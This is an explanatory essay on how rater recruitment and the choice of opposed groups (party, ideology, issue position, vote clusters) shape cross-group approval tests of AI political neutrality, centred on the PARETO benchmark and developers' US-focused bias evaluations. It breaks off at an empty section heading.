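# How the recruitment of raters skews tests of whether opposed groups accept AI outputs

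## What a cross-group approval test measures

In a cross-group approval test, people on opposite sides of a political issue rate the same AI answer. The answer counts as neutral, or at least acceptable, if both sides approve of it. Nobody has to define an unbiased answer in advance because the raters decide, so the results depend heavily on who the raters are.

In a test about school vouchers, a user might ask a chatbot whether tax money should help parents pay for private or religious schools. The chatbot replies in about 150 words, with a sentence acknowledging that people disagree, a paragraph for vouchers, an equally long paragraph against them, and a closing line about the trade-offs. A hundred people who favor vouchers and a hundred who oppose them then read the reply and rate their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response." Each side's approval score is its average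 rating, converted to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). If supporters average 0.70 and opponents 0.66, the approval gap is 0.04, and the tester has some grounds for saying that both sides find the answer acceptable, though some people on each side will not. One participant in a real test of this kind objected to a balanced answer on vouchers because they thought the subject has only one side.

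The idea comes from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), which borrowed it from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under that policy, the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly, even if they disagree with each other. Stray proposed that an AI model should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray named this standard maximum equal approval.

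### The test, step by step

In May 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published a large test of the idea and released the data under the name PARETO. It is the fullest example so far, and any such test has to go through the same steps.

The team hand-picked 20 controversial US issues, including abortion, gun control, labor unions and the electoral college. It based the wording of each issue's two positions on existing poll questions. For each issue, it then collected ten user questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, with two at each of five slants from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. Answers to loaded questions received lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

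Each of the 200 questions got eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which received the question and a length limit but no political instruction. GPT also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced answer. For the balanced answer, GPT was instructed to compress its two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, with an opening and a closing that took no side. The argument for the policy came first in half of the balanced answers. No chatbot writes this way by default, so the balanced answer's score indicates what careful two-sided writing can achieve, not how well GPT performs as a product.

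The team recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. It set targets for liberals, moderates and conservatives, and toward the end it offered conservatives higher pay because they were harder to find. It dropped 51 people in quality checks and kept 7,434. Each rater stated a position on the issue before reading the answer, and the team used only that position to assign the rater to a side.

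The dataset contains 208,152 ratings, because 7,434 raters each judged four answers on seven statements. This total overstates the amount of evidence, since each reading of an answer produced seven ratings. There were 29,736 readings, or fewer than 19 per answer with both sides counted together. The team therefore pooled the ten questions on each issue, which gives roughly 186 readings for each kind of answer on each issue, or about 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. Averages over all 20 issues rest on far more readings, so they are more reliable than the score for any single issue.

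### Whom the raters stand for

Researchers run such a test to learn about larger groups than the 7,434 people who took part. The population is the whole group that a result describes, for instance all US adults who oppose vouchers. The pool is the part of the population that a recruitment channel can reach, here those with a Prolific account. The sample is the people who actually rate the outputs.

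Survey researchers distinguish probability samples from opt-in samples. For a probability sample, Gallup explains, researchers build or obtain a list of everyone in the population, such as all household addresses, and draw from it at random, so that every entry has a known chance of selection. People volunteer for an opt-in sample, and nobody can calculate the chance that a given person would see the invitation and accept it. Pollsters need known chances of selection to calculate a margin of sampling error, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022) warns that quoting one for an opt-in sample may mislead.

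PARETO uses an opt-in sample of raters from Prolific. Its published 95% confidence intervals show how much the scores would vary if the team recruited more people of the kind who join Prolific. The intervals don't account for any difference between how these people and other Americans react to AI answers, and no number of extra Prolific raters would reveal one.

Probability samples can also misrepresent the population. Many online surveys now use probability-based panels, standing groups of people whom researchers first contacted by random draw. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* notes that researchers know the chance of selecting each address or phone number for such a panel, but not the chance that the person there will join or keep answering. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, cite a poll with random contact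 that underrepresented young people by 10 percentage points and overrepresented people with postgraduate degrees by 12. They argue that random contact still limits the damage because the researcher picks whom to invite, so eager volunteers from the rest of the population cannot join.

Quotas and weighting are two common ways to correct a lopsided sample. A quota is a target number of raters with some characteristic, and Brick (2014) describes a quota sample as one that only has to hit those targets. Weighting happens after the ratings are collected and counts some raters more than others. If people over 60 make up 30% of a side's members but 15% of its raters, each of them counts double. Pew Research Center gives every opt-in respondent an initial weight of 1, because it has no selection probabilities to use, and then adjusts the weights until the sample matches population benchmarks.

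Neither repair can correct for a trait that nobody measured. According to Bailey and Brick, weighting works if people within each demographic group who respond have the same views as people in that group who do not. For an approval test, this means assuming that a 45-year-old voucher opponent who rates chatbots for a few dollars reacts to chatbot prose much like a 45-year-old voucher opponent who would never sign up. That could be true, but matching the age distribution doesn't show that it is.

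### What the Berkeley team found

The table gives the average approval scores over the 20 issues. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on an issue, whatever they call themselves, and "liberal side" means those who took the more liberal position. The last two columns concern maximum equal approval, which is formally defined below.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it is on the Pareto frontier | Issues where it is the maximum equal approval answer |
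|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Four of the five default models got higher approval from the liberal side, and GPT had the widest gap, at 0.12. Grok's average gap was close to zero only because its answers pleased the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. The balanced answers came within 0.01 of equal approval, and each side's approval of them was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer that argued only its own case. On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

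The rating scale has five points, so each step is worth 0.25: "disagree" is 0.25, "neither agree nor disagree" is 0.50 and "agree" is 0.75. A score of 0.60 is therefore less than half a step above neutral, while GPT's 0.72 with the liberal side is just short of "agree." The gap of 0.12 between the two sides is about half a step. These differences are real, but the scores are average ratings, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of people approved.

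A mildly content side and a sharply split one can also have the same average score. If 40% of a side choose "agree" and the other 60% choose "neither," the score is 0.60. It is also 0.60 if 60% choose "strongly agree" and 40% choose "strongly disagree." Counting the percentage who approve, as Stray first suggested, would give 40% in the first case and 60% in the second, so comparing two tests requires knowing which measure each one reports.

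The wording of the question also affects the level of agreement. PARETO's raters agreed more readily that an answer was fair, or summarized the issue well, than that they could trust the AI or would use it again. Agreement with "I approve of this AI response" fell in the middle, which is one reason the team used it for the main results. Replacing an answer that took the rater's side with a balanced one lowered approval by up to 10% on average, but lowered agreement that the answer was fair by 2% or less. People can apparently find an answer fair and still like it less. The broad pattern held for all seven statements, with the balanced answer ahead and most defaults leaning liberal, so the wording here mainly affected the level of agreement.

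Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a paper on how the collection of human labels shapes AI training data, cites the classic survey finding that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

Changing the question can even change which answer wins. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026) had 1,208 US participants rate answers to 60 questions, and scored each model by the share of opinion clusters its answers represented. Models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. These scores are not comparable with PARETO's, which average agreement rather than count clusters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which used an AI judge in place of human raters, found that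 asking whether the whole answer represents a given user often favored answers that took one stance. The paper then changed the judge's instructions to reward an answer for including the user's view among others. A test of neutrality should almost certainly ask whether an answer includes the rater's view, rather than whether the whole answer represents the rater.

### Maximum equal approval

High approval from one side is easy to get, and so is equal approval, since an answer that everybody hates will do. Maximum equal approval rules out both. Write A(y) for side A's approval score for an answer y, and B(y) for side B's. The answer y lies on the Pareto frontier if there is no other answer y′ for which

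- A(y′) > A(y) and B(y′) ≥ B(y), or
- A(y′) ≥ A(y) and B(y′) > B(y).

An answer is on the frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest approval gap between the two sides, which PARETO measures as |A(y) − B(y)|.

The averages in the table illustrate how the two conditions work together, although the team applied them issue by issue. Grok's default has a gap of 0.01, and no answer has a smaller one. But the balanced answer scores higher with both sides, so Grok's default is off the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's defaults are also off the frontier, because Claude's default scores higher than each of them with at least one side and no lower with the other. Five answers remain: the two one-sided ones, Claude's default, GPT's default and the balanced answer. The balanced answer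 has the smallest gap of the five, so it is the one selected.

In theory, the two sides should give the winner exactly equal scores. The team reasons that a text has endless small variants, each shifting approval slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous curve and cross the line of equal approval at a single point. In practice, a tester has only a handful of answers and "maximum" means the best of those, so a different set of eight could produce a different winner with a different level of approval.

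When there are few answers to choose from, the rule can also pick a poor one. Suppose one answer scores 0.50 with side A and 0.51 with side B, while another scores 0.80 and 0.505. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the first because its gap is smaller, even though it scores 0.30 lower with side A and only 0.005 higher with side B. That seems like a bad trade. The maximin rule, which chooses the answer whose lower score is highest, avoids it. The team tried this rule and another that uses the ratio of the scores. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues each time, so the problem did little harm in this dataset. A tester with fewer or stranger answers should also run the maximin version.

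### Level, gap and ranking

A cross-group approval test measures three things: the level of approval on each side, the gap between the sides, and the ranking of the answers. A skewed rater pool can distort one of these without affecting the others.

If people who join online platforms are friendlier to AI than people who stay away, and this adds 0.05 to every score on both sides, the measured approval levels will be too high, but the gaps, the rankings and the maximum equal approval answer will stay the same. This kind of error could affect PARETO's finding that every issue has an answer above 0.60 on both sides, but not its finding that GPT's default leans liberal.

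If the skew affects only the conservative side, so that its recruited members rate every answer 0.05 higher than the whole side would, GPT's gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. Each side still ranks the eight answers in the same order, so the frontier, which depends only on those orders, doesn't change. But the winner does. Claude's default now scores 0.69 and 0.70, and its gap of 0.01 beats the balanced answer's gap of 0.04, from scores of 0.73 and 0.69. On these averages, a shift of about 0.035, or one seventh of a step on the rating scale, is enough to make Claude's default the winner. Under the maximin rule, it takes slightly more than 0.05. The choice of a winner is therefore more fragile than the ranking within either side, and a published winner should come with its margin.

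Within-side skew is a difference between the recruited members of a side and all of its members in the population. It can change how answers rank when it affects the ratings of some answers more than others. Suppose half of a side's members hold their position firmly and half hold it loosely. The firm half rate a balanced answer 0.50 and an answer arguing their own case 0.85, while the loose half rate the balanced answer 0.80 and the one-sided answer 0.65. Across the whole side, the one-sided answer leads, 0.75 to 0.65. If the recruits are 20% firm and 80% loose, the balanced answer leads, 0.74 to 0.69. This reversal can happen even when every rater is honest and the quotas for age, sex and race are full.

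Nobody knows the true mix of firm and loose partisans on Prolific, and these numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. On abortion, conservative approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer arguing the conservative case. The team attributed such large drops to people who objected to seeing the other side included at all. A pool with too few of those people would make the drop look smaller than it is.

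Recruitment can affect the result in several ways. The platform determines who can take part, and quotas and pay affect who agrees to. The rule for sorting raters determines which group's average includes each rater's scores. Screening removes people, possibly more from one side than the other, and a long session can tire those who remain.

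## Deciding which raters count as opposed

After collecting the ratings, an evaluator has to decide whose scores to average together. In the United States, evaluators can sort raters by party, self-described ideology, position on the issue, or clusters that an algorithm finds in the raters' votes. The same ratings can produce a wide approval gap under one rule and a narrow one under another.

Suppose 50 liberals and 50 conservatives rate an answer about labor unions, and 45 of the liberals and 25 of the conservatives support unions. Ratings depend only on the rater's view of unions, with supporters giving the answer 0.8 and opponents 0.4. Grouping raters by their view of unions gives a gap of 0.40, but grouping them by ideology gives a gap of only 0.16, since liberals average (45 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 50 = 0.76 and conservatives average (25 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.4) / 50 = 0.60.

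If a share p of liberals and a share q of conservatives support a policy, the ideology gap equals (p − q) times the issue gap. Here that is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.40, or 0.16. If the two groups support the policy at the same rate, the ideology gap is zero, however much the answer favors one side.

Sorting by issue doesn't always give the larger gap, though. Suppose every liberal rates the answer 0.7 and every conservative rates it 0.5, whatever they think of unions, perhaps because the conservatives trust AI less. The ideology gap is then 0.20. The 70 union supporters, 45 of them liberals, average 0.63. The 30 opponents, 25 of them conservatives, average 0.53. The issue gap is about 0.10, so an evaluator who sorts by issue reports about half the imbalance of one who sorts by ideology.

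Recruitment can skew the test more when raters are sorted by ideology than when they are sorted by their position on the issue. In the first version of the example, suppose that only 15 in 50 of all US conservatives support unions, but the platform disproportionately attracts those who do. The ideology gap in the population would be (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.40 = 0.24, but the test would report 0.16. The issue gap would be 0.40 in both the population and the test. Sorting by position removes this skew, although union supporters on the platform may still hold that position less strongly than union supporters elsewhere.

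### Party

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford released a test that compared raters by party. Raters compared pairs of anonymized answers and said which way the answers leaned politically, rather than how much they approved of them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments covering 24 models and 30 topics.

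*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters in both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left. On 18 of the 30 questions, raters perceived nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger lean and saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's models, which raters on average couldn't distinguish from neutral. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans.

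The most persuasive part of the result is that the parties agree. If only Republicans had perceived a left lean, general suspicion of AI companies could have explained it, but it is much harder to explain why Democrats would invent a bias in their own favor. Still, perceived slant and approval are different measures. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the paper that introduced PARETO, that a refusal to answer may have no slant and still win little approval.

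Sorting raters by party assumes that party is the division that matters for the answer, and the evaluator has to decide who belongs to each party. Harrison describes the partisans in the 2025 test as self-identified, so the raters classified themselves. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* covers a later run, from the late summer of 2025, and describes the raters in that run as a representative sample of Americans without naming the supplier. "Representative" can describe a probability sample or an opt-in sample with the right mix of ages and incomes, so anyone judging such a test needs to know which one the evaluator used.

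A comparison of two parties leaves out independents, whom the later run treated as a third group. Like Democrats, they perceived less left lean than Republicans did, though even Democrats perceived a left lean in three of the five major models. Most Americans who first call themselves independent will name a party they lean toward if asked, and many of these leaners hold quite partisan views. An evaluator who counts leaners with their parties will have larger groups, and possibly different scores, than one who excludes them. Evaluators who publish a party gap should state whether they included leaners.

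Party members also disagree among themselves. *Preempting Polarization* (Kashner and Stalinski, 2024) reports a 2022 experiment on net neutrality with people whom Prolific listed as Republicans. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 70% of them expressed full support for Republicans for Congress, but just under 40% expressed full support for Donald Trump in 2024, and almost 20% expressed none. These questions came after the experiment, which might have nudged the answers but seems unlikely to have created a split of that size. If another platform attracts fewer Republicans who reject Trump, its Republican raters could give different scores even if both platforms supply the same number of Republicans.

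Grouping raters by party still has advantages. Researchers can ask the same party question on every topic and in every study, instead of choosing and defending a new question for each issue. The public argument is also about party. Politicians who complain about "woke AI" mean that chatbots favor the other camp, and a company that wants to answer them needs to know what members of each camp think. A gap that comes from partisan distrust of AI, as in the second version of the union example, shows up more clearly when researchers group raters by party or ideology than by their views on the issue.

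The 2025 party test ranked xAI's models second for left lean, and the later run ranked Grok first, but PARETO found almost no average gap for Grok. The model versions and user questions also changed, and PARETO measured approval instead of slant, so nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the difference comes from how each team formed its sides. Reporting PARETO's scores by party as well would at least remove that explanation.

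### Self-described ideology

An evaluator can instead ask people whether they are liberal, moderate or conservative. This works for independents with clear political leanings, and it separates a conservative Democrat from a liberal one. It assumes that raters use these words in roughly the same way and that the words predict their views on the issue. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether most of the public has an ideology in any meaningful sense, so the evaluator needs to check both assumptions.

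PARETO allows a partial check. Each rater stated a position on four issues, drawn at random from the 20. Stray and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these positions, which finds the axis along which people's answers vary most, then the perpendicular axis that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first axis ran from liberal to conservative. But the second accounted for almost as much variation, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were more closely aligned with it than with the first. Many self-described liberals fell on the conservative half of the first axis and vice versa, and moderates were spread along all of it.

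Most raters also gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers on their four issues, but this is weaker evidence against ideological labels than it seems. Suppose each person picks the answer that fits their ideology 80% of the time, independently on each issue. The chance that all four answers fit is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so about 59% of these people would still give a mixed set. An evaluator can conclude from a mixed majority that ideology is an imperfect guide to issue positions, but not that it is useless.

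Grouping raters by ideology understates the ratings gap between a policy's supporters and opponents when ideology is an imperfect guide to their positions. If 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives support a policy, then by the formula for the union example, the gap between liberals and conservatives is 60% of the gap between supporters and opponents, provided that only positions on the policy affect ratings. The share would be lower on an issue like unions, where opinion cuts across the main political divide. Because the understatement would vary by issue, an evaluator who ranked issues by the gap between liberals and conservatives could mistake a weak link between ideology and opinion for a fair answer.

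A test that compares only liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates. PARETO's recruitment targets were 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. At those shares, such a test would discard about 1,100 of the 7,434 raters. These are the people least likely to judge an answer on partisan grounds, so leaving them out could make the country look more divided about chatbots than it is. Counting them as liberals or conservatives would make it look less divided than it is. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting moderates' approval separately.

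### Position on the issue

PARETO sorted raters by their answer to one question per issue, with two options and no way to be undecided. The team searched the Roper Center's iPoll archive of past surveys, and then the web, for a question that captured the main disagreement. On gun control, pollsters had asked whether protecting gun rights or controlling gun violence was more important (nine surveys), whether people favored stricter gun laws (14 surveys), and whether it was more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership (39 surveys between 1993 and 2024). The team preferred the third wording because it had a long record and its two options were the most clearly distinct. In PARETO's version, raters chose between stricter gun control measures and broad Second Amendment rights.

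This approach assumes that one question can divide people on the issue. Someone who wants both universal background checks and broad gun rights has to pick one. On abortion, Pew Research Center has offered four answers, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases, and PARETO merged them into two. This groups people who would allow abortion only after rape with people who would never allow it, though the two may react differently to an AI answer that describes exceptions sympathetically.

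Small changes in wording can change which side a rater is on. The PARETO paper lists a survey question about canceling $10,000 of each borrower's federal student debt, but the matching position in its list of what raters saw mentions canceling college debt without giving an amount. Some people would surely support $10,000 of relief and oppose canceling all student debt, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should copy the wording that raters saw.

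Because there is no undecided option, every rater is put on a side, including those without a view. Some of the surveys PARETO drew on let people say they neither favored nor opposed a policy, including an AP-NORC question on school vouchers. Removing that option can narrow the measured gap between the sides. Suppose 40 committed supporters rate an answer 0.8, 40 committed opponents rate it 0.4, and 20 undecided people rate it 0.6. If the undecided split evenly when forced to choose, the two sides average 0.76 and 0.44, and the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Dropping the undecided would restore the 0.40 but ignore a fifth of the audience. It seems better to let people say they are undecided, report their approval separately, and ask the others how strongly they hold their position.

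The makeup of the pool still affects the results when raters are grouped by their own positions on an issue. In the union example, 5 of the 30 union opponents are liberals, or 17%. If the platform instead delivers 70 liberals and 30 conservatives with the same views on unions, there are only 22 opponents, and 7 of them, or 32%, are liberals. The smaller group's average is noisier, and its score will also shift if liberal and conservative opponents of unions like different kinds of answers. PARETO's team used ideological labels for recruitment partly because a politically balanced group of raters helped to fill both sides of each issue.

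Sorting raters by their side on each issue also shows which topics offset each other in Grok's near-zero average gap. Its answers did better with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the five default models did better with the conservative side. An evaluator who sorts raters by party can also report results by topic, but would then have to separate an answer's lean from the mix of opinions within each party.

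To summarize 20 issues in one chart, however, Stray and colleagues needed a common axis, so they labeled one position on each issue liberal and the other conservative. The data support the labels in that people who took the liberal position on one issue were more likely to take it on every other. In the union example, though, half of the conservatives would count toward the liberal side. A newspaper reader would probably take "leans liberal" to mean that liberals like a model's answers, but the liberal side on each issue is made up of the people who took the position labeled liberal, whether or not they are liberals.

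### Clusters in the raters' votes

All of these approaches require someone to name the sides in advance. Polis, an online platform for public consultations, finds them in how people vote. Participants submit short comments on a policy question and vote to agree or disagree with comments from other people. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe what happens next:

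1. The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills the empty cells with estimates.
2. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each person's long row of votes to a point on a flat map. People who vote alike land close together.
3. It runs k-means clustering on the map. This algorithm places a chosen number of centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
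4. For each comment, it calculates the approval rate in every cluster and multiplies the rates together. Polis calls the product group-aware consensus.

If a comment's score is the product of its approval rates in two clusters, a comment approved by 90% of one cluster and 20% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a comment approved by 60% of each scores 0.36. Multiplication rewards comments that do reasonably well in every cluster, which is close to the aim of a cross-group approval test. An evaluator could score AI answers the same way.

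The product can still be higher when approval is unequal. In an example from Blair and colleagues, one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people in total approve of a comment. If the approval rate is 60% in both groups, the product is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, the product is 1.0 × 0.43 = 0.43, so Polis would rank this comment higher despite the gap of 0.57 between the groups' approval rates. With two groups of 50, the equal split would rank higher. The relative size of the clusters depends on who took part, so the pool can affect which kind of comment ranks highest. Remesh, another consultation platform, usually works with groups specified beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. This maximin rule ranks the equal split higher in both cases.

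Clustering assumes that the comments people vote on cover the divisions that matter. If nobody submits a comment about religion, religious and secular participants may look identical. Clustering also assumes that each person casts enough votes to be placed on the map. PARETO's raters, who stated only four positions each, formed visible clumps on the team's chart, and the team attributes the clumps to the small number of questions rather than to real factions. An evaluator who ran k-means on that chart might well have mistaken the clumps for opposed groups.

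Clustering people by the same ratings that the test will later compare creates another problem. Suppose the raters have no political disagreement, but half are generous and give every answer 0.7, while the rest are strict and give every answer 0.5. The algorithm will find two groups with an approval gap of 0.20 that has nothing to do with politics. The clusters should come from separate votes on policy statements.

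Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division into groups, since people who agree on taxes may split over immigration. To score a comment x, they take another comment y, separate the people who approve of y from those who don't, and multiply x's approval rates in the two groups. In their smallest example, two of six people approve of y. One of these two approves of x, as do three of the other four, so the product is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. They repeat this for every y and average the results. In their experiments, on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, scores of this kind were more robust than Polis's own when many votes were missing. An evaluator who asks each rater for a dozen issue positions could score AI answers the same way, without having to choose a single division.

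Cluster analysis assigns every participant to a group, so it keeps moderates and independents and leaves out only people who never entered the pool. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, which used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. They aimed to match US adults on age, gender, income and geography. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the organizers favored statements that had strong support in both. But a sample can match the country on all four characteristics and still miss people who share an outlook, such as those who dislike AI too much to join an online exercise about it.

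Suppose the population has two large camps and a small one, and the small camp doesn't take part. Statement P has approval rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three camps, while statement Q has 0.7 in each. If a statement's score is the product of its approval rates, P scores 0.64 and Q scores 0.49 among the two camps that took part. With all three camps present as separate clusters, P would score 0.064 and Q would score 0.343. The small camp's absence reverses the ranking, and no one could tell from the votes that a camp was missing.

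Recruiting a few people from the missing camp wouldn't help much. If 20 of them join 980 people from the large camps, k-means will probably put them in whichever large cluster is nearer. P's approval in that cluster drops from 0.80 to 0.77, and P still wins easily. An evaluator who suspects that a camp is missing has to recruit enough of its members to form a cluster, or name the camp in advance and report its score separately.

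Stray and colleagues suggest a more principled way to decide which groups deserve a side, called proportionally representative clustering. If an evaluator wants k sides from n people, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k like-minded people. With four sides, the threshold is a quarter of the sample. The rule is sensible, but whether a group meets the threshold depends on who was recruited. A group that makes up 26% of the population but only 20% of the rater pool would lose its guarantee.

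### Labels that raters gave earlier

Platforms such as Prolific store participants' past answers about their politics, and researchers use them to choose whom to invite. These answers can become outdated. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, found that typical campaign messages don't move people from one party to another, but partisanship does change over time. When they described extraordinary events that favored the other party, such as an economic collapse caused by a person's own party, 12% of partisans imagined switching.

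Party labels seem reliable. When Kashner and Stalinski asked their Prolific Republicans about party again, 94.5% still identified as Republicans, and most of the others were independents who leaned Republican. Only between 1% and 2% were neither. If a fraction e of each side belongs to the other, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one, so an error of 1.5% on both sides would turn a gap of 0.40 into 0.39. How to classify the leaners is a larger question. This evidence covers only Republicans' party labels, so it gives less reason to trust labels like "moderate," which people may apply to themselves more casually.

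Prolific marks a stored answer as expired when it is out of date. Stray and colleagues kept raters with expired answers in their data. This didn't affect the sorting, because they assigned each rater to a side using an answer given during the survey. Outdated answers could only upset the balance of recruits. If the team had sorted raters by their stored answers, the outdated ones would have put people on the wrong side or on no side.

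Stored labels are fine for finding raters, but fresh questions are better for sorting them. An evaluator can ask about issue position, party and ideology in about a minute. The questions should come before the first AI answer, because conversations with a chatbot can change political attitudes, and an answer might shift the position a rater reports. The questions won't catch people who misstate their politics to get into a study, but they let the evaluator calculate the gap by each measure from a single set of ratings. The evaluator should name the main measure before looking at the scores. Otherwise it would be easy to try all three, with and without leaners and moderates, and publish the smallest gap.

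## Opposed groups outside the United States party system

An evaluator who runs a cross-group approval test outside the United States has to identify the opposed groups in each country. Some of PARETO's issues are less useful for this outside the United States. Gun control, for example, divides far fewer people in Britain, where Parliament banned nearly all private handguns in 1997. Political labels also change meaning between countries. Australia's Liberal Party and Japan's Liberal Democratic Party are both conservative.

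Splitting raters into liberals and conservatives is most misleading where the main dispute divides both groups. In Catalonia, both the left and the right have parties that want independence from Spain and parties that oppose it. If the left and the right support independence at the same rate, the formula from the union example gives an ideology gap of zero, even for an answer that one side of the independence dispute dislikes.

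In a country with many parties, a two-way split also hides disagreements within each half. Germany's Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD are both right of center, but their voters could react very differently to an answer about asylum.

The labels "left" and "right" can describe voters badly even in a contest between two candidates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programs during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on the volunteers' answers predicted their choices more accurately than the assumption that people on the left always picked Lula's proposals and people on the right always picked Bolsonaro's. That assumption was fairly easy to beat, since the models had much more information than a single label, but the result does suggest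 that many Brazilians hold views from both programs.

Where political divisions follow religion or ethnicity, a rater's side may depend more on the community they belong to than on their opinions. In Northern Ireland, an evaluator could ask people whether they are Protestant or Catholic, or whether they are unionist, nationalist or neither. The two questions produce different groups, because many people from both religious backgrounds choose "neither." The second question is probably better for recruiting raters to judge AI outputs about Irish unity, because it is closer to the constitutional dispute.

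The two sides may also read different texts if they speak different languages. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians would read either two translations of one answer or two answers that the model wrote separately. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models corrected users' false statements less directly in Hindi and Yoruba than in English, German or Chinese. Its two German annotators also declined to label some adjectives as praise, even though their English translations, such as "vivid," seemed to be praise. A gap in ratings between Belgium's language groups could therefore come from wording rather than politics. An evaluator can estimate how much of the gap comes from wording by asking some bilingual raters to score both versions.

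### The axis in the developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish political-bias tests built around American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged." On immigration, the first asks why the country funds "racist border militarization," while the last describes an invasion and asks about using the military. An AI grader, rather than a panel of liberals and conservatives, scores the answers.

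OpenAI began its bias tests with US English and reports early signs that its "axes of bias" are consistent across regions. These axes are kinds of behavior, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or refusing without good reason. A model could well show the same kinds of bias in every region, but an evaluator still wouldn't know whether Hindus and Muslims in India both accept its answer about a disputed religious site. Translating a prompt about the Mexican border into Hindi wouldn't show this either.

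Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing ideological perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally with both. Anthropic acknowledges that the test mainly covers current US political discourse and does not assess performance in other countries' politics. It was still using the same pairs in September 2026, when it reported an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt. The report with that score also includes tests of harmful requests in seven languages, so the company can clearly run multilingual evaluations, but finding the right opposing perspectives for each country would take more work than translation.

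Meta has published less about its method. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left," according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), and said it wanted Llama to articulate "both sides" of a contentious issue. According to interest.co.nz's *Facebook owner Meta stirs up controversy with new Llama 4 AI*, Meta found that Llama 4 refused unequally on fewer than 1% of debated questions and showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Meta did not say which way the remaining answers leaned.

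Meta says it tested its later model Muse Spark against policies meant to ensure "ideological balance," a phrase that could refer to any set of groups. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has sections on honesty, sycophancy and scheming, but none on political bias. Stray and colleagues, who compared the political tests of all three companies, conclude that each considers only US liberal-conservative slant and that none uses human evaluations. The companies' documents support this conclusion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's references to left lean and two sides suggest the same, but they are weaker evidence.

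A good score on any of these tests therefore says little about whether opposed groups elsewhere accept a model's answers.

### Scoring three or more groups

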